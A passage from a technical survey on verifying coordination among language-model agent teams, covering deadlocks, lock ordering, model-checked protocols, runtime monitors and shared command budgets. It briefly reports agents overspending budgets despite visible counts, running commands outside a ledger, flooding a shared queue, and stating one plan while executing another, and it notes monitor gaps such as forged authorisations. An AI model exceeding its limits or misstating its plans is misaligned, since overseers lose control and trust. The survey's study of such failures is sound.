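| One writer per file | A changed only `total.py`, B only `receipt.py` | pass |
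| Deployed version is the approved one | Reviewer approved c2, deployer deployed c3 | fail |

The interface test misses the error because dollars and cents are both numbers. It would have caught the error if the coders had declared the output as an amount in cents. The plan test catches the error without any information about money, but only because the harness made each coder cite a version of the plan. The plan test would still miss a coder that cited plan 2 and wrote code for plan 1.

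The failed deployment test shows that customers are now using code that nobody approved, which the rule was meant to prevent. It doesn't show that c3 contains a mistake, since Coder B may only have corrected a spelling.

The plan test could have raised an alarm at 10:06, before either coder had saved any code. But it would also raise one whenever one coder picked up the planner's new version before the other. Kaminka and Tambe's soccer players had the same brief disagreements when they changed plans. A practical rule would give the coders a few minutes to agree, or require only that they agree before the reviewer starts.

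In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested whether acting early helps with a similar change of units. One agent replaced an invoice field in dollars with one in cents while another wrote code that used the field. With Claude Opus 4.8, none of 15 runs worked without coordination, and none of 15 worked when a monitor noticed the edit and warned the second agent that a teammate might be changing the file. All 15 worked when a planner told the second agent about the new field before that agent started and merged the first agent's code first. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in three of five runs with the planner.

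The planner gave the second agent information that was both earlier and more specific, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of specificity. The experiment also covers only one small scenario, in which Muku had specified in advance which files each agent would change and which data it would use, which somebody has to work out in a real project.

### How this differs from monitoring robots

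A harness can record actions exactly. Unlike a formation monitor, the deployment test needs no threshold, because two commit identifiers are either equal or different. Checking a rule like this one catches every violation and raises no false alarms, as long as the log is complete and every action goes through the harness. Errors arise when the rule doesn't capture what the designer wanted, as with the interface test that treated dollars and cents alike.

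Intentions are much harder to establish because a language-model agent, unlike the helicopter pilots with their plan trees, can state one plan and carry out another. Acting against its own reasoning is among the most common failure modes in MAST, and broken promises caused about a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues read closely. A monitor should test what agents have done whenever it can, and treat what they say they will do as weaker evidence.

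*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes three ways language-model agents break the assumptions of older theories of coordination. One is that messages are free text with no guaranteed format. Each message that Overseer read named a plan from a known list, but a coder's message that "the totals are sorted out now" could mean that the code is finished, that it passes its tests or that the coder has decided how to write it. A harness can avoid some of this ambiguity by requiring a form with fixed fields for important events such as approvals. The monitor may need a language model to interpret other messages, which brings back the uncertainty of plan recognition.

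The meaning of a message can also drift as agents pass it on. A planner asks for "a fast checkout", a coder takes this to mean few steps, and a reviewer tests how quickly the page loads. No single message is clearly wrong, so no relationship breaks at any one moment. Comparing each agent's understanding with the original request would work better than comparing it with the previous message, but this again requires judgement.

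The third difference is that the same agent can behave differently when it receives the same input twice, so one successful run is weak evidence that a team is reliable. If a team breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, it still has a 35% chance of getting through ten test runs without breaking it. The rules therefore have to be checked while the team is in use. Variation also makes it harder to learn normal behaviour from past runs, which is how Overseer recorded which messages to expect. A written rule avoids this problem because it can allow any sequence of actions that ends with the approved code on the live site.

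*MAESTRO* reports that a team of language-model agents can fail without producing any error message. The result may look like finished work, so the failure can be hard to notice.

Many of the underlying problems are old. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) point out that researchers studied communication and coordination in teams of software agents for decades before language models. In their view, the difference is that designers now describe roles in ordinary language and leave the rules of communication implicit, whereas earlier designers could specify and verify them formally.

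## Locks and message order in teams of language-model agents

In the online-shop pipeline, the rule that each file has only one writer was checked against the log. A harness can also enforce the rule with a lock, and it then has a record of which agent holds each file. Kaminka and Tambe's soccer monitor, by contrast, had to infer from the players' behaviour whether two of them were on the same plan. But a lock makes other agents wait, which gives the team a new way to fail.

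Suppose a developer agent and a build agent share a code repository and a build server, each with its own lock. The developer's instructions are to lock the repository and then the build server. The build agent's instructions are to lock the build server and then the repository. Most of the time one agent finishes before the other starts, but the steps can also fall in this order:

1. The developer locks the repository.
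2. The build agent locks the build server.
3. The developer asks for the build server and waits.
4. The build agent asks for the repository and waits.

Two agents deadlock when each holds a lock the other needs and won't release it until it gets the other lock, so both wait forever. Both agents have followed their instructions, so checks on each agent alone pass. A check on mutual exclusion passes too, because each lock has only one holder. The deadlock breaks a different rule, that agents must never wait for each other in a circle. A harness can test for this by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds the lock it wants, and looking for a closed loop.

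Ordinary testing can easily miss a deadlock. Suppose two agents each do their job once an hour, at a random moment, and hold their first lock for 10 seconds before asking for the second. They deadlock only if they take their first locks within 10 seconds of each other, which happens about once in 180 hours. A hundred one-hour tests would have a 57% chance of missing the deadlock.

The standard way to prevent deadlock is to put the locks in a fixed order and forbid any agent to ask for a lock that comes before one it already holds. If the developer is waiting for a lock that the build agent holds, the build agent can only be waiting for a later lock, whose holder can only be waiting for a still later one, so the chain never leads back to the developer. Each agent can follow this rule by looking only at its own locks, so in this case checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee that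 the agents never wait for each other in a circle. The rule also forbids some harmless behaviour, such as taking the locks in the opposite order when no other agent wants them.

### Language models at the philosophers' table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models avoid deadlock without such a rule. It used Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

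When the agents acted simultaneously, they deadlocked in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. With only 20 or 30 games for each model, GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the rules around it:

| Change | Games with a deadlock |
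|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered agents left | 0% |
| Agents sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The agents deadlock because they are identical and make the same move at the same time. According to Hasan and BusiReddyGari, one round of messages is too few for the agents to settle on different moves, but three rounds are enough. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices outside the game. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a code branch with the same name.

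The percentages probably overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and no agent has two, although an agent could still put its fork down. It also counts games that run out of time as deadlocks. Claude Opus 4.5 agents deadlocked by this definition in 60% of games even when they took turns, largely because they kept choosing to wait.

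### Searching every order of events

A designer can look for deadlocks before the agents start. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, automated this with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that designs the team's rules of coordination from a description of the task:

1. The model writes down a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels. A channel is a one-way queue of messages between agents, with a fixed set of labels such as "submit" and "revise".
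2. It writes coordination code for each agent, specifying when to take a lock, send a message or wait for one. Where an agent has to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft, the code lists every possible decision.
3. A program called TLC, which is a model checker, explores every order in which the agents could act and every decision they could make.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it outputs the sequence of steps that leads there. The language model uses this counterexample to repair the code, and TLC checks it again.
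5. Each agent receives its own part of the verified code in its prompt. While the team works, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology does not allow.

The two-lock example is small enough to search by hand. Each agent can hold nothing, hold its first lock, hold both locks or have finished:

| Developer | Build agent holds nothing | Build agent holds the server | Build agent holds both | Build agent has finished |
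|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds nothing | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Holds the repository | possible | **deadlock** | impossible | possible |
| Holds both | possible | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Has finished | possible | possible | possible | both done |

The locks rule out three of the 16 combinations. In the other 13, at least one agent can take another step, unless both have finished or they are deadlocked because each holds one lock. If both agents have to lock the repository first, 12 combinations remain and none is a deadlock.

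Real protocols have far more combinations. For the dining philosophers, Xia, Li and colleagues' model had 336 states with three agents, about 17,000 with five and 867,000 with seven. Across their 48 test tasks, the number of states ranged from 30 to 7.7 million, but TLC checked each task in less than a minute, and usually in less than a second.

TLC checks four main properties:

- Mutual exclusion: no two agents ever hold the same lock.
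- No deadlock: the team never reaches a state in which no agent can act before the work is finished.
- No orphan locks: no agent finishes while still holding a lock.
- Drained channels: when all the agents have finished, no message is left unread.

The check does not test whether the team makes progress. A reviewer can reject every draft forever without breaking any of the four rules, which Xia, Li and colleagues deliberately allow because repeated rejection can be legitimate. One agent may also wait indefinitely while others keep taking the lock it needs. Nor does the check assess the quality of the work, so agents can use a flawless protocol and still produce a bad report.

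The search is exhaustive only within limits, such as a maximum of three messages in each channel. Xia, Li and colleagues raised the message limit to five and seven for five of the tasks with the most channels. Four still passed, and one took too long to check at any limit. They also warn that simplifying a protocol so that TLC can finish may remove behaviour the task needed.

### Deadlocks caused by messages

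All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and the other 18, all of which involved messages, needed between one and four repairs. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt because the language model put the locks in alphabetical order.

In one of these tasks, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock that takes 97 steps to reach. The analyst prepares figures once for each researcher and then leaves. The reviewer asks the fourth researcher for a revision, so that researcher requests new figures and waits for the analyst, which has already left. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer. No lock is involved, and the analyst has done everything its instructions required.

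The first repair made the analyst stay until every researcher had reported that it was finished, instead of leaving after a fixed number of requests. A second repair fixed a similar fault in the reviewer. Someone testing this team might never see the deadlock, because it occurs only if a revision request arrives after the analyst has left.

Another task had the same opposite-order locks as the developer and build agent, and a reviewer that left after three approvals. Xia, Li and colleagues ran the faulty protocol nine times, and none of the runs deadlocked. The team met all its objectives when nothing else went wrong, but only 79% when the researchers made one tool call fail and 71% when they made two fail. With the repaired protocol, the team met every objective in all nine runs. The reviewer's departure matters when failed tool calls send agents back to repeat earlier steps.

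### What the verified protocols changed

To test whether verification helps real agents, Xia, Li and colleagues ran all 48 tasks under four set-ups, with two small models and with zero, one or two injected faults, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| Set-up | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
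|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| The same prompts, without the topology check | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents share only a chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. The chat-room teams came close to this even when they eventually finished, because 61% of their tool calls needed a resource that another agent was using.

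These four set-ups differ in more than verification, so Xia, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment to isolate its effect. On 15 tasks, they gave teams either a protocol that had passed TLC's check or one that had failed it, with the same monitor in both cases. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with the verified ones. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults.

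Designing and verifying a protocol was a one-time step that took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average. Each run by the team then took 93 seconds and cost about $0.19, compared with about 304 seconds and $0.10 for a single agent doing the whole task.

The benefit may be different for current models. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in teams with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two set-ups. Enforcement may therefore help stronger models less. Xia, Li and colleagues also designed the tasks themselves, choosing work that requires agents to share locks and exchange messages.

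### Why monitored teams still deadlocked

TLC had found no deadlock in any of the protocols, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs ended in deadlock or livelock. This happened because TLC checks the order of every agent's steps, while the monitor checks only whether each step is on a list of allowed ones. The list specifies which agent may send which label to whom and which locks each agent may take, but not when.

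Suppose the verified protocol requires both the developer and the build agent to lock the repository first. The topology lists both locks for both agents. If the build agent ignores its prompt and requests the build server first, the monitor accepts the request because the build agent is allowed to use the build server, and the deadlock that TLC ruled out is possible again.

Even without checking order, the monitor appears to have prevented many deadlocks, since the same prompts led to more than twice as many without it. It rejected 1,354 requests in the 432 runs with GPT-5 mini. When the monitor rejects a request, the agent learns immediately that it has used the wrong channel or label. Without the rejection, the message may not reach its intended recipient, which keeps waiting.

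Xia, Li and colleagues suggest having the monitor also record how far each agent has got in its own code and reject steps taken out of turn. This would check each agent separately, but it could protect the whole team because TLC has already examined what happens when all the agents follow their code together, and because the shared locks and channels make them wait for each other at the right points. The relationships between agents would then be checked mostly before the run.

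Stricter enforcement also has a drawback. The mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock, but its teams met every objective in fewer than half of the runs. When a tool failed in a way the protocol did not cover, the mediator could not adapt, and the last few objectives remained unfinished. A monitor that enforced every step could have the same weakness.

### Deriving each agent's program from one workflow

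A designer can write one description of the whole team's work and derive the agents' programs from it, instead of writing the programs separately and searching them for deadlocks. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) take this approach in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. In their language, the designer writes "Planner sends the plan to Reviewer" once, and a procedure called projection turns it into a "send" in Planner's program and a matching "receive" in Reviewer's, so the designer can't forget either half.

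Decisions need more care because other agents may not know which choice was made. In the paper's main example, Planner decides whether a plan needs review. If it does, a human Reviewer sends a critique to a fourth participant, Orchestrator, which combines it with the result from Executor; otherwise, no critique is sent. Orchestrator cannot tell which case it is in by waiting, because a late critique looks the same as no critique. It also cannot tell from the order in which messages arrive, because Executor may finish before Reviewer.

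Projection therefore adds a control message. Each decision belongs to one agent, which must announce it to every other agent involved in either branch. Orchestrator can then determine whether to read the critique before taking Executor's result from the queue. Some messages of this kind are unavoidable. If one agent repeats a step until a private coin toss comes up tails, and another must take one step each time, the second agent needs a message from the first to determine when to stop.

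Bollig and colleagues defined a set of programs as deadlock-free if every partial run can be continued to a complete one. They proved that projection always produces deadlock-free programs from a correctly typed workflow, and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Unlike TLC's result, the proof holds for queues of any length. It also covers workflows that a language model writes while the team is running, so the model does not have to be good at avoiding deadlocks.

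The approach also fixes a weakness of TraceFix, which puts each agent's code in its prompt, so the agent may depart from it. A projected program calls the language model only for particular steps, such as writing the plan, and the program determines what comes next. However, the agents can no longer reorganise their coordination when something unexpected happens.

A deadlock-free workflow can still run forever, because the agent in charge of a loop may always choose another round. It can also enforce the wrong relationship. In the review example, Planner sends the plan to Executor without waiting for the critique, so Executor may carry out a plan that Reviewer is about to reject. A designer who wants a role dependency in which execution follows approval has to specify that order in the workflow, and projection will then preserve it. The language also has no locks, so agents that share a laboratory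 instrument would have to pass permission to use it from one to another in messages.

Fixed message formats may help negotiations too, although the evidence is slight. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared free conversation with a protocol that specifies whose turn it is and what counts as an offer or an acceptance. With the protocol, all 30 negotiations ended in agreement for each of the two models tested, compared with 29 for one model and 28 for the other in free conversation. Checking each message against the rules before delivering it also made the outcomes less variable.

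### Violations that no single event shows

A monitor can enforce order without knowing the agents' programs if it remembers what has already happened. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built such a monitor for simulated military logistics and medical evacuation. In one scenario, an agent makes four requests:

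1. It asks for an aircraft to carry the protective medical emblem.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It changes the cargo list, where a free-text note now mentions ammunition.
4. It asks the aircraft to cross the line.

Each request is acceptable alone, but together they would send ammunition across the front line under a medical emblem. To refuse the fourth request, the monitor needs a record of the first, the aircraft's destination and the text of the note in the third.

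Many of its rules have the form "if this happens now, that must have happened before". For example, an aircraft may launch only if it received clearance within a set period beforehand. The online shop's rule about deploying only approved code has the same form.

The monitor tries each request on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it, and refuses the request if the result breaks a rule. In both military simulations, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it, and it refused none of the harmless sequences. In another test, a language model that had not been told the rules still found a permitted way to finish about four out of five of the missions in which the monitor had refused a request.

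This protection extends only to actions that pass through the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule about locations, and a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that required a real one. Most of the experiments also involve one agent at a time. Every event records who caused it, so a single stream could cover a whole team, but the results do not show how well that would work.

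Rules about the past cannot catch every coordination failure, because they cannot require an agent to act eventually. Once the analyst in the survey-paper task has left, the researcher, reviewer and editor wait, and the monitor receives no further requests to refuse. Detecting that kind of deadlock takes a time limit or a record of who is waiting for whom.

### A thousand agents and one database

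Some shared infrastructure enforces mutual exclusion without a separate monitor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

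The database handles simultaneous changes through transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. An agent typically claims a task by sending one conditional instruction, "make me the owner of this task if it has no owner." If two agents send it at the same moment, the database processes one first, and the other agent finds that the task is taken. This is the lock that records its holder's name, with the check and the change combined so that no other agent can claim the task between them.

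Such a claim also avoids circular waiting, because an agent that fails to get a task can pick another instead of waiting while it holds something else. But a claim can still become an orphan lock if its owner crashes. Letting claims expire solves this, but a slow agent may then lose a task it is still working on, and two agents end up doing the same work. The database also cannot detect that two tasks with different names are the same.

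The team also had protection against conflicts, since each agent worked on its own branch and had to submit its proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. Lean can verify a proof without any information about the agent that wrote it, so the check on each agent's work was unusually strong, and coordination mattered mainly for avoiding wasted work. The run's success therefore does not show that a database would be enough for a team whose pieces of work can each pass their tests but fail when combined.

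Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an earlier proof that took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. According to Zhang, Peng and colleagues, the first attempts at it failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A platform solved this by recording which statements were ready to work on. It also kept each statement in a separate file so that agents did not have to edit the same files.

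Agents can behave much worse when they share a resource and have no way to coordinate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Preventing a violation or detecting it

Locks prevent violations by making agents wait, but the wait may last seconds or minutes while another language-model agent decides what to write. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, compared locking with letting agents work freely and checking for conflicts at the end.

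In Khan's example, a travel agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the wrong day, although it read the record correctly and no software malfunctioned. Failure lists such as MAST largely leave out this kind of error. Khan attributes the omission to benchmarks that rarely make agents compete for the same data.

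A lock would stop anyone from changing the date until the booking was complete. The alternative is to let the change through and, just before booking, check whether anything the agent read has changed. If it has, the agent discards its work and starts again. In Khan's tests, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the end used about 8% more tokens on one type of task, with no clear increase on the others.

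Without protection, agents acted on outdated information in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task, but Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results. Checking at the end adds little work when conflicts are rare, because agents seldom have to redo anything. If conflicts are frequent, agents may discard so much work that waiting for a lock would have been quicker.

Khan also proved that the program for detecting these errors is sound and complete with respect to the errors' formal definitions. The proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Without that assumption, the detector may miss cases. An agent that read an old date might have written the same thing after reading the new one, so comparing logged values doesn't always show whether the old date made a difference.

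Detection is enough only if the team can still undo the damage. Databases often let deadlocks happen, then look for the loop of waiting transactions and cancel one, which is safe because the database can reverse that transaction's unfinished changes. A harness can do the same with two agents editing files in separate branches, but it cannot recall an email or a payment. For those actions, the check has to come before they take effect, as in Kekatos and colleagues' monitor, or the agents have to take their locks in a fixed order to prevent deadlock.

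Prevention can also work better than retrying when the failure is reversible. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents with different users placed a group food order. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did, because in a rerun an agent can still order without knowing what the others want. But the block doesn't help if a message hasn't been sent yet, and a team that keeps exchanging messages could delay its order indefinitely.

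## Limits that bind a whole team but no pair of agents

Most relationship checks compare two agents at a time, and whether that is enough depends on the rule. If all the agents must have the same plan, a team of ten needs only nine comparisons between neighbours, because if A's plan matches B's and B's matches C's, then A's matches C's. Mutual exclusion can also be checked two agents at a time, but a monitor has to compare all 45 pairs, because A and C may both hold a lock that B doesn't.

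Checking agents in pairs can miss a breach of a limit on the team's total. Suppose three agents may run 20 commands between them, and each runs 8. Every pair passes because any two agents have run only 16, but the team has run 24. Changing the pairwise test doesn't help. If it rejects two agents that run 8 commands each, it raises a false alarm when the third runs none. If it accepts them, it misses the case where all three run 8.

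### When comparing pairs is enough

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a general condition for when agreement between pairs of agents guarantees that all the pieces fit together, based on a theorem that Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved for databases in the early 1980s. If every pair of agents that shares information agrees, the guarantee holds when the links between those pairs form a tree, but not when they form a loop.

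Three agents, A, B and C, must each choose one of two data formats. A and B agree to use the same format, B and C agree to use the same format, and A and C agree to use different ones. Any two of these agreements can hold together, but not all three. A monitor that only checks whether each pair can keep its agreement will pass all three pairs. Comparing the formats after the agents have chosen reveals the problem, because at least one pair must have broken its agreement. But agents often exchange plans, ranges and conditions before they commit to anything, and at that stage pairwise checks can miss the conflict.

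Checking larger groups doesn't solve this in general. If four agents form a ring with three "same" rules and one "different" rule, any three of the rules can hold together, but all four cannot. In a similar ring of 100 agents, a monitor could check any 99 rules together and find nothing wrong.

For some kinds of rule, checking every pair of agents is enough. Suppose several agents need a time for a joint test, and each is free for one unbroken stretch of the day. If every two stretches overlap, there is a time that suits everyone, however many agents there are. This is not guaranteed when an agent's free time has gaps. If one agent is free at 9 and 10, another at 10 and 11, and a third at 9 and 11, each pair shares an hour but all three share none.

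A team can also remove the loops by having every agent reconcile with a single hub. The overlaps then form a star, which is a kind of tree, so checking each agent against the hub is enough. This works only if the hub holds all the information that two or more agents share. An orchestrator that receives only summaries doesn't qualify, because two agents can still disagree about something the summaries leave out. For a shared budget, the hub has to hold the running total, and every agent has to spend through it.

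### A conversion error that appears only around a loop

Heng's clearest example of a loop involves three agents that work on the same steel beam. Design measures its length in metres and sends it to Fabrication in millimetres. Fabrication converts it to inches for Cost, which converts it back to metres. Fabrication divides by 25 instead of 25.4:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metres to millimetres | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 mm |
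| Millimetres to inches | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 in (should be 39.37) |
| Inches to metres | 40 × 0.0254 | 1.016 m |

Forty inches is a plausible length for the beam. Converting it back with the same wrong factor gives exactly 1,000 millimetres, so checking that each conversion can be reversed doesn't reveal the error either. The error appears only when the length has passed through the whole team and returns 16 millimetres too long.

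A network of reversible conversions is consistent exactly when converting a value around any loop returns the original value. To check this without testing every loop, a monitor can pick links that connect all the agents but form no loop, carry a value along those links, and compare the results at each remaining link. For n connected agents with e links, this takes e − n + 1 comparisons, which is 1 for the three beam agents and 36 for ten agents all linked to each other.

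Heng planted one wrong link in each of 600 simulated networks. Pairwise checks found none of the errors, testing every loop of up to six links found 66%, and the method above found all of them. The proof already guaranteed this last result, and because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in practice. The method doesn't identify which conversion is wrong, and it misses errors that cancel out. For example, if Cost multiplied by 0.025, the beam would come back as exactly 1 metre.

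Robots that combine their maps face a similar problem, because matches made in the same area can contain similar errors. *DRACo-SLAM2* (2025) describes a consistency test for underwater robots that compares map matches across a group. The test extends an earlier one for pairs.

### Situations that look alike to the whole team

A hub or a loop check can only use information that somebody has recorded. Heng's main theorem covers what happens when the deciding fact is missing. Let x be a possible state of the world, Ω(x) everything the team observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid there. A policy π chooses an action from what the team observes. It is always valid if

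π(Ω(x)) ∈ C(x) for every x.

By the theorem, such a policy exists exactly when every group of states that look alike to the team shares at least one valid action. A policy makes the same choice in all states that look alike, so if it is always valid, that choice must be valid in each of them. Conversely, if every group shares a valid action, a policy can choose that action throughout the group.

Discussion between the agents doesn't help, because their messages contain only what follows from their existing observations. Guessing helps only a little. If k states look the same to the team but each needs a different action, the chances of guessing right in each state add up to at most 1, so in at least one state the chance is at most 1/k.

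The theorem is close to common sense, and Heng credits the underlying idea to earlier work in reinforcement learning and distributed computing. Kaminka and Tambe's attacker 1 met the same limit when it could not tell whether the scout had switched plans.

The theorem is useful for deciding what a harness has to record. If a harness records only whether any commands are left in the budget, it cannot distinguish 10 remaining commands from 1. It therefore cannot determine whether a request for 5 is within budget, and can safely accept only one command at a time. The theorem also shows that a harness doesn't need to distinguish between states if some cautious action, such as stopping to ask, is valid in all of them.

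To test the theorem, Heng asked GPT-6 Sol to name the current version of a shared setting from each of 40 logs, in which three teams had changed, reverted and restored it. With the whole log, the model was right every time. When Heng hid the last event, three answers were equally possible, and the model was right in 12 to 17 of the 40 cases. Guessing would give about 13. More reasoning, a second agent to verify the answer and a majority vote made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

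In a follow-up with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than guessing, with at most 6 right answers. It nearly always assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing.

### A budget of 20 commands

For the shared total, Heng used a task from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams with separate roles. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor writes and runs the code, and a Verifier approves the result. Operating-system permissions keep each agent to its own role. The Verifier is a weak safeguard in this set-up. In one set of experiments, Verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that the automatic grader rejected.

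In Heng's task, the whole team could run 20 commands. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and each set-up had five runs:

| Set-up | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Harness holds the count and refuses further commands | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the Executor, 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands. Seeing the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still well over the limit of 20. When the harness enforced the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20 commands, and the harness refused between 1 and 32 further attempts.

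The zero in the third row was certain in advance because the harness blocks the 21st command. The more informative findings are that a visible count was not enough to keep teams within the limit and that enforcing the limit didn't hurt their work. Teams with the enforced limit averaged 0.874 for progress on the task, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams.

The look-alike theorem does not explain why four of the five teams overspent when they could see the count, since they had the information they needed to stop. As Heng acknowledges, such a failure comes from how the team works, so other models might respect a visible count. The evidence is also thin, with five runs per set-up on one model and a sole author, Heng, who works at a company, Tote AI.

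Agents that each respect the limit can still exceed it together if they act at the same time. With 10 commands left, two agents can each see that 6 will fit and each run 6, for a total of 12. The harness therefore has to check the total and record the use in one step, as the shared database did when agents claimed tasks. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes checking whether a request fits from reserving the amount. With reservations, the system sets aside 6 commands for the first agent and refuses the second agent's request. Nobody knows in advance exactly how much text a model will produce, so the system reserves the maximum and corrects the figure afterwards.

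*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, points out that computer clusters and networks have controlled access to shared resources this way for decades.

Quotas replace the shared count with two per-agent checks. They are stricter than the original rule, because 16 commands by the Executor and 4 by the Verifier would be within the budget but over the Executor's quota. The teams with quotas had a higher average score (0.960) than the teams with the enforced total, but the scores are not comparable because Heng had also dropped an approval requirement that the teams with the enforced total still had to meet.

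In an earlier version of the experiment, enforcing the limit made no difference because the harness counted only entries in the task's ledger. The teams ran 22 to 67 commands that the ledger didn't record.

### Totals made of uncertain amounts

In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) combined three existing programs that plan an itinerary, a budget and a packing list. Each program works correctly alone, but attractions, flights and hotels all draw on the same money. When the programs ran one after another, they broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the requests that had a budget and a feasible plan. The test deliberately used tight budgets. When the results were weighted by the budgets that real users chose, the rate was 5.2% of all requests with a budget.

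The plan had to have at least a 90% chance of staying within the budget. This condition has to apply to the total. Suppose the flight and the hotel each cost $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and their prices tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.5). If the prices follow a normal distribution, three ways of calculating the necessary budget give different answers:

| Method | Budget needed |
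|---|---|
| Treat the two prices as independent | $2,181 |
| Calculate the risk of the total, including the correlation | $2,222 |
| Add a separate 90% allowance for each price | $2,256 |

The first method would approve a budget of $2,200, which is too small, and the third would reject one of $2,240, which is enough. Dev and colleagues found both errors in their system. When they treated the prices as independent, 92% of the approved plans carried too much risk. Separate allowances were safe but produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when they calculated the risk of the total.

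Fixed quotas were also less reliable than in Heng's experiment. For budgets between the minimum and 10% above it, reserving 5% of the money for attractions broke the limit in 1% of requests, while reserving 30% broke it in 43%. A quota works only if the designer can predict roughly how much each part will need.

Dev and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the planning programs as tools and told them the 90% rule. Between 15% and 30% of the agents' plans broke the money limit. The typical violation was small, with a 10.3% chance of overspending instead of the permitted 10%. Adding a verifier reduced the failure rate by at most 2 percentage points because it tested each plan on the same simulated prices the agent had used to choose it. A plan can look safe on those prices just because it happens to suit them.

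Their own solution estimates the total first and plans the itinerary and the budget together only when money is tight. It then tests the plan on new simulated prices. None of its plans failed an independent simulation, but that simulation used the same price model. If real prices vary 25% more than the model assumes, only 0.7% of the plans meet the 90% rule.

Probabilities have to add up in a similar way. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four language models about the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. Each model was given one of four sectors and estimated the probability that the company would come from it. The sectors covered every possibility, so the estimates should have added up to 1, but their total was 2.50. Each estimate was a valid probability and would have passed a per-agent check. Kotawala proves that separate checks guarantee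 a consistent result only when the set of allowed combinations is a product, a condition the lock example failed.

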